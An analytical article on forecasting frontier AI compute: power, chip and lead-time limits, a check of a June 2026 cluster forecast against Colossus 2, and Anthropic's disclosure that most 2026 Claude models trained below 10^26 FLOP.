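| Epoch AI, thresholds | Investment in one run, about 3 times a year | $200 billion cluster by 2030 | Power and chips, from 2030 |
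| Epoch AI, lead times | OpenAI's compute, 2.2 times a year | $1 trillion cluster in about 2035 instead of 2030 | Longer waits for construction |
| EPRI, 2025 | Training compute, 4.2 times a year | 4 to 16 GW for one run in 2030 | Not modeled |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Sites under construction | 2.3 GW of IT power at one site in May 2028 | Construction delays |

The 2024 study gets its power figure for 2030 as follows:

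1. Meta used 4×10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including overhead, the cluster needed 27 MW.
2. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 will use 2×10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much.
3. Chips will be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic will double that, and runs will last 3 times as long. Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
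4. The run therefore needs about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

The study then asks how large a run each potential limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site, 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several sites, 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
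| Delays between successive steps of the computation | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the first limit in this ranking, but chips follow closely. The central estimate for chips is 9×10^29 FLOP, or 4.5 times the 2×10^29 that the study considers likely to be feasible. If compute grows fourfold a year, that gap is only 13 months of growth. Solving the power problem would therefore allow little extra growth unless chip production also grew faster than expected. The range for chips alone covers a factor of 50, or nearly three years of growth, so the order could easily be wrong.

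The study's estimate of power supply already looks too low. It assumed that all US data centers would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company would have a third of that and could use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for one training run. AI data centers worldwide reached 30 GW by the end of 2025, and Ostrovsky now projects 100 GW for AI in the US alone by 2030. With the same shares, one run could then use about 26 GW. The study called its 30 GW estimate conservative because it inferred what utilities could build from forecasts of what they expected to build.

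Epoch AI used power estimates to correct the dollar projections in its forecast of models above compute thresholds. It projected investment in the largest run, then added up the power that all the projected runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in two of the three scenarios, so Epoch lowered the projected investment. In the final scenarios, the largest cluster costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion in 2030. In the middle scenario, investment grows only 20% a year after 2030 because power and chips are scarce.

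That forecast and Pilz and colleagues' both reach $200 billion, but the first has investment in the largest run roughly tripling each year, while the second has the cost of the largest cluster growing 1.9 times a year. Starting from the $7 billion Colossus cluster, the faster rate would bring the $200 billion date forward from June 2030 to spring 2028.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

The lead-times argument is about investors as much as construction. Investors don't know how much money larger AI models will make, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They will more likely pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. Each step takes longer than the last because bigger projects need things that take longer to build:

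| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

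Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025. If that grew 2.2 times a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, reducing average growth over the decade to about 1.5 times a year.

The size of the delay depends on whether the extra waits accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year once for each increase would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI estimates a delay of about five years because it assumes that the waits accumulate as the company grows. It acknowledges that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, that developers can seek permits before they have funding, and that investors might learn to judge a model's value before its release.

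Later evidence suggests the estimates for large data centers were somewhat pessimistic. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. The lead-times article estimated that Meta's Hyperion site would pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI projected in September 2026 that it would have 1,676 MW of IT power in January 2028. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025 and nearly a gigawatt of IT power 16 months later.

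These build times don't refute the argument. Epoch AI measures them from the start of construction, while the lead times in the argument begin with planning and end when customers can use the new model. Chip factories also have the longest wait in the table, and neither a faster grid connection nor an on-site power plant would shorten it. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 shows no slowdown yet, but a company can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing chip production.

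The argument applies to a company's total compute, not directly to its training runs. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

### The first forecast to come due

Pilz and colleagues published a forecast for June of each year:

| June | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
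|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| 2029 | 8 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The costs leave out the buildings, which they expected to add about $10 billion per GW, or $90 billion in 2030.

The largest site in mid-2026 was Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power. Its facility power was probably between 1.0 GW, if its overhead matched that of the first phase of Colossus, and 1.2 GW, if its overhead was typical.

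The cost is harder to establish. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) gives Epoch AI's figure of $48.7 billion for the whole Memphis campus, which had 1.29 GW of IT power that September. But that figure is just the campus's power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual price of about $38 billion per GW. At Epoch AI's $26 billion per GW for servers and networking, the hardware in Colossus 2 would have cost $25 billion.

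Chip prices give a partly independent estimate. At the GB300's price-performance, the chip alone costs about $11,300 per H100-equivalent. Applying Pilz and colleagues' factors for servers, networking and discounts raises that to $19,400, so 1.1 million H100-equivalents would cost $21 billion.

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 2.2 |
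| Facility power | 600 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW | 1.7–2.0 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $21–25 billion | 1.5–1.8 |

All three forecasts were too low. The power forecast was probably slightly further off than the cost forecast, but the ranges overlap and the underlying estimates are rough. Power, which Pilz and colleagues expected to become the main constraint, grew faster than they projected. The power-limited projection at the start of this section has the largest site reaching 1.0 GW in March 2028, but it had reached that by mid-2026.

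Some of the error comes from rounding. Applying the growth rates exactly from March 2025 gives about 630,000 H100-equivalents, 710 MW and $15.6 billion for June 2026. Colossus 2 was five to nine months ahead of these figures on all three measures. So the projected proportions of compute, power and cost were roughly right, and the main error was that the projected growth was too slow.

The choice of date also matters, because the size of the largest known site grows in jumps. On May 28, the largest site Epoch AI had observed was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 times the forecast. About a month later, Colossus 2 raised the record to 2.2 times the forecast. There could also be a larger site that Epoch AI doesn't know about, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September.

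Projections based on construction sites have done better over a few months, though they miss expansions. In June, Epoch AI expected Abilene to have 1 million H100-equivalents on November 1, and it had 1,019,000 late that month. The same projection showed no site exceeding 1.1 million before October 2027, but Colossus 2 reached about 1.5 million by the end of November 2026.

The two methods are closer together for 2028 than for 2026, though the largest site would still be ahead of the 2025 forecast. Epoch AI's September projection for May 2028 is 2,263 MW of IT power, which would be 2.4 to 2.9 GW of facility power. Pilz and colleagues' forecast for that June is 2 GW. At Epoch AI's prices, the hardware would cost about $59 billion, compared with $50 billion.

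On December 6, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 would double its IT power to about 2.5 GW within about 30 days, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. That would pass the record projected for May 2028 almost a year and a half early. The site would have to add about 42 MW a day, about 20 times its pace between June and November.

### Do larger clusters still mean larger training runs?

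From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters stayed about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so a forecaster could use one to predict the other.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published company data that cast doubt on this (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The data cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

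Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses for training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figures include post-training.

By the standards of 2026, 10^26 FLOP is small. It is a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing 4.2 times a year from Grok 4, they would have reached nearly 4×10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Here is what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic:

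- Colossus 2 could finish it in two days.
- Over 100 days, it would need about 29,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic.
- With New Carlisle's chips, that is about 37 MW of IT power.
- At March 2026 rental prices for H100s, it would cost about $160 million, or 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

Neither money nor the power available at a single site can have stopped Anthropic from training larger models. Its compute was scarce because it also had to serve customers and run experiments. A forecast of the largest cluster still gives an upper limit on the largest training run, but the actual run may be much smaller. For most of these Claude models, New Carlisle was at least 28 times as fast as a 100-day training run required, compared with a factor of ten in the older data.

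However, the disclosure covers only one company and "most" of its models. Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish also says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so competitors may need larger runs for similar results.

OpenAI may be following a different path. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Larger training runs could explain the faster improvement, but so could better algorithms or data, and researchers disagree about what it means.

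Developers can also improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining results, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards good results. This also takes compute, so clusters remain just as useful, but the size of the pretraining run becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do.

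If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute as well, the recent growth trend of 4 to 5 times a year is partly a result of their errors. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 and 80 in its other scenarios) may also be too high. Outsiders can't check the count because most companies keep their training compute secret. Lawmakers have used compute thresholds like this one to decide which models to regulate. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, partly because the higher threshold can miss capable models.

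To predict training runs from clusters, forecasters would need to know what share of its compute each company uses for training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how AI developers allocate their compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.
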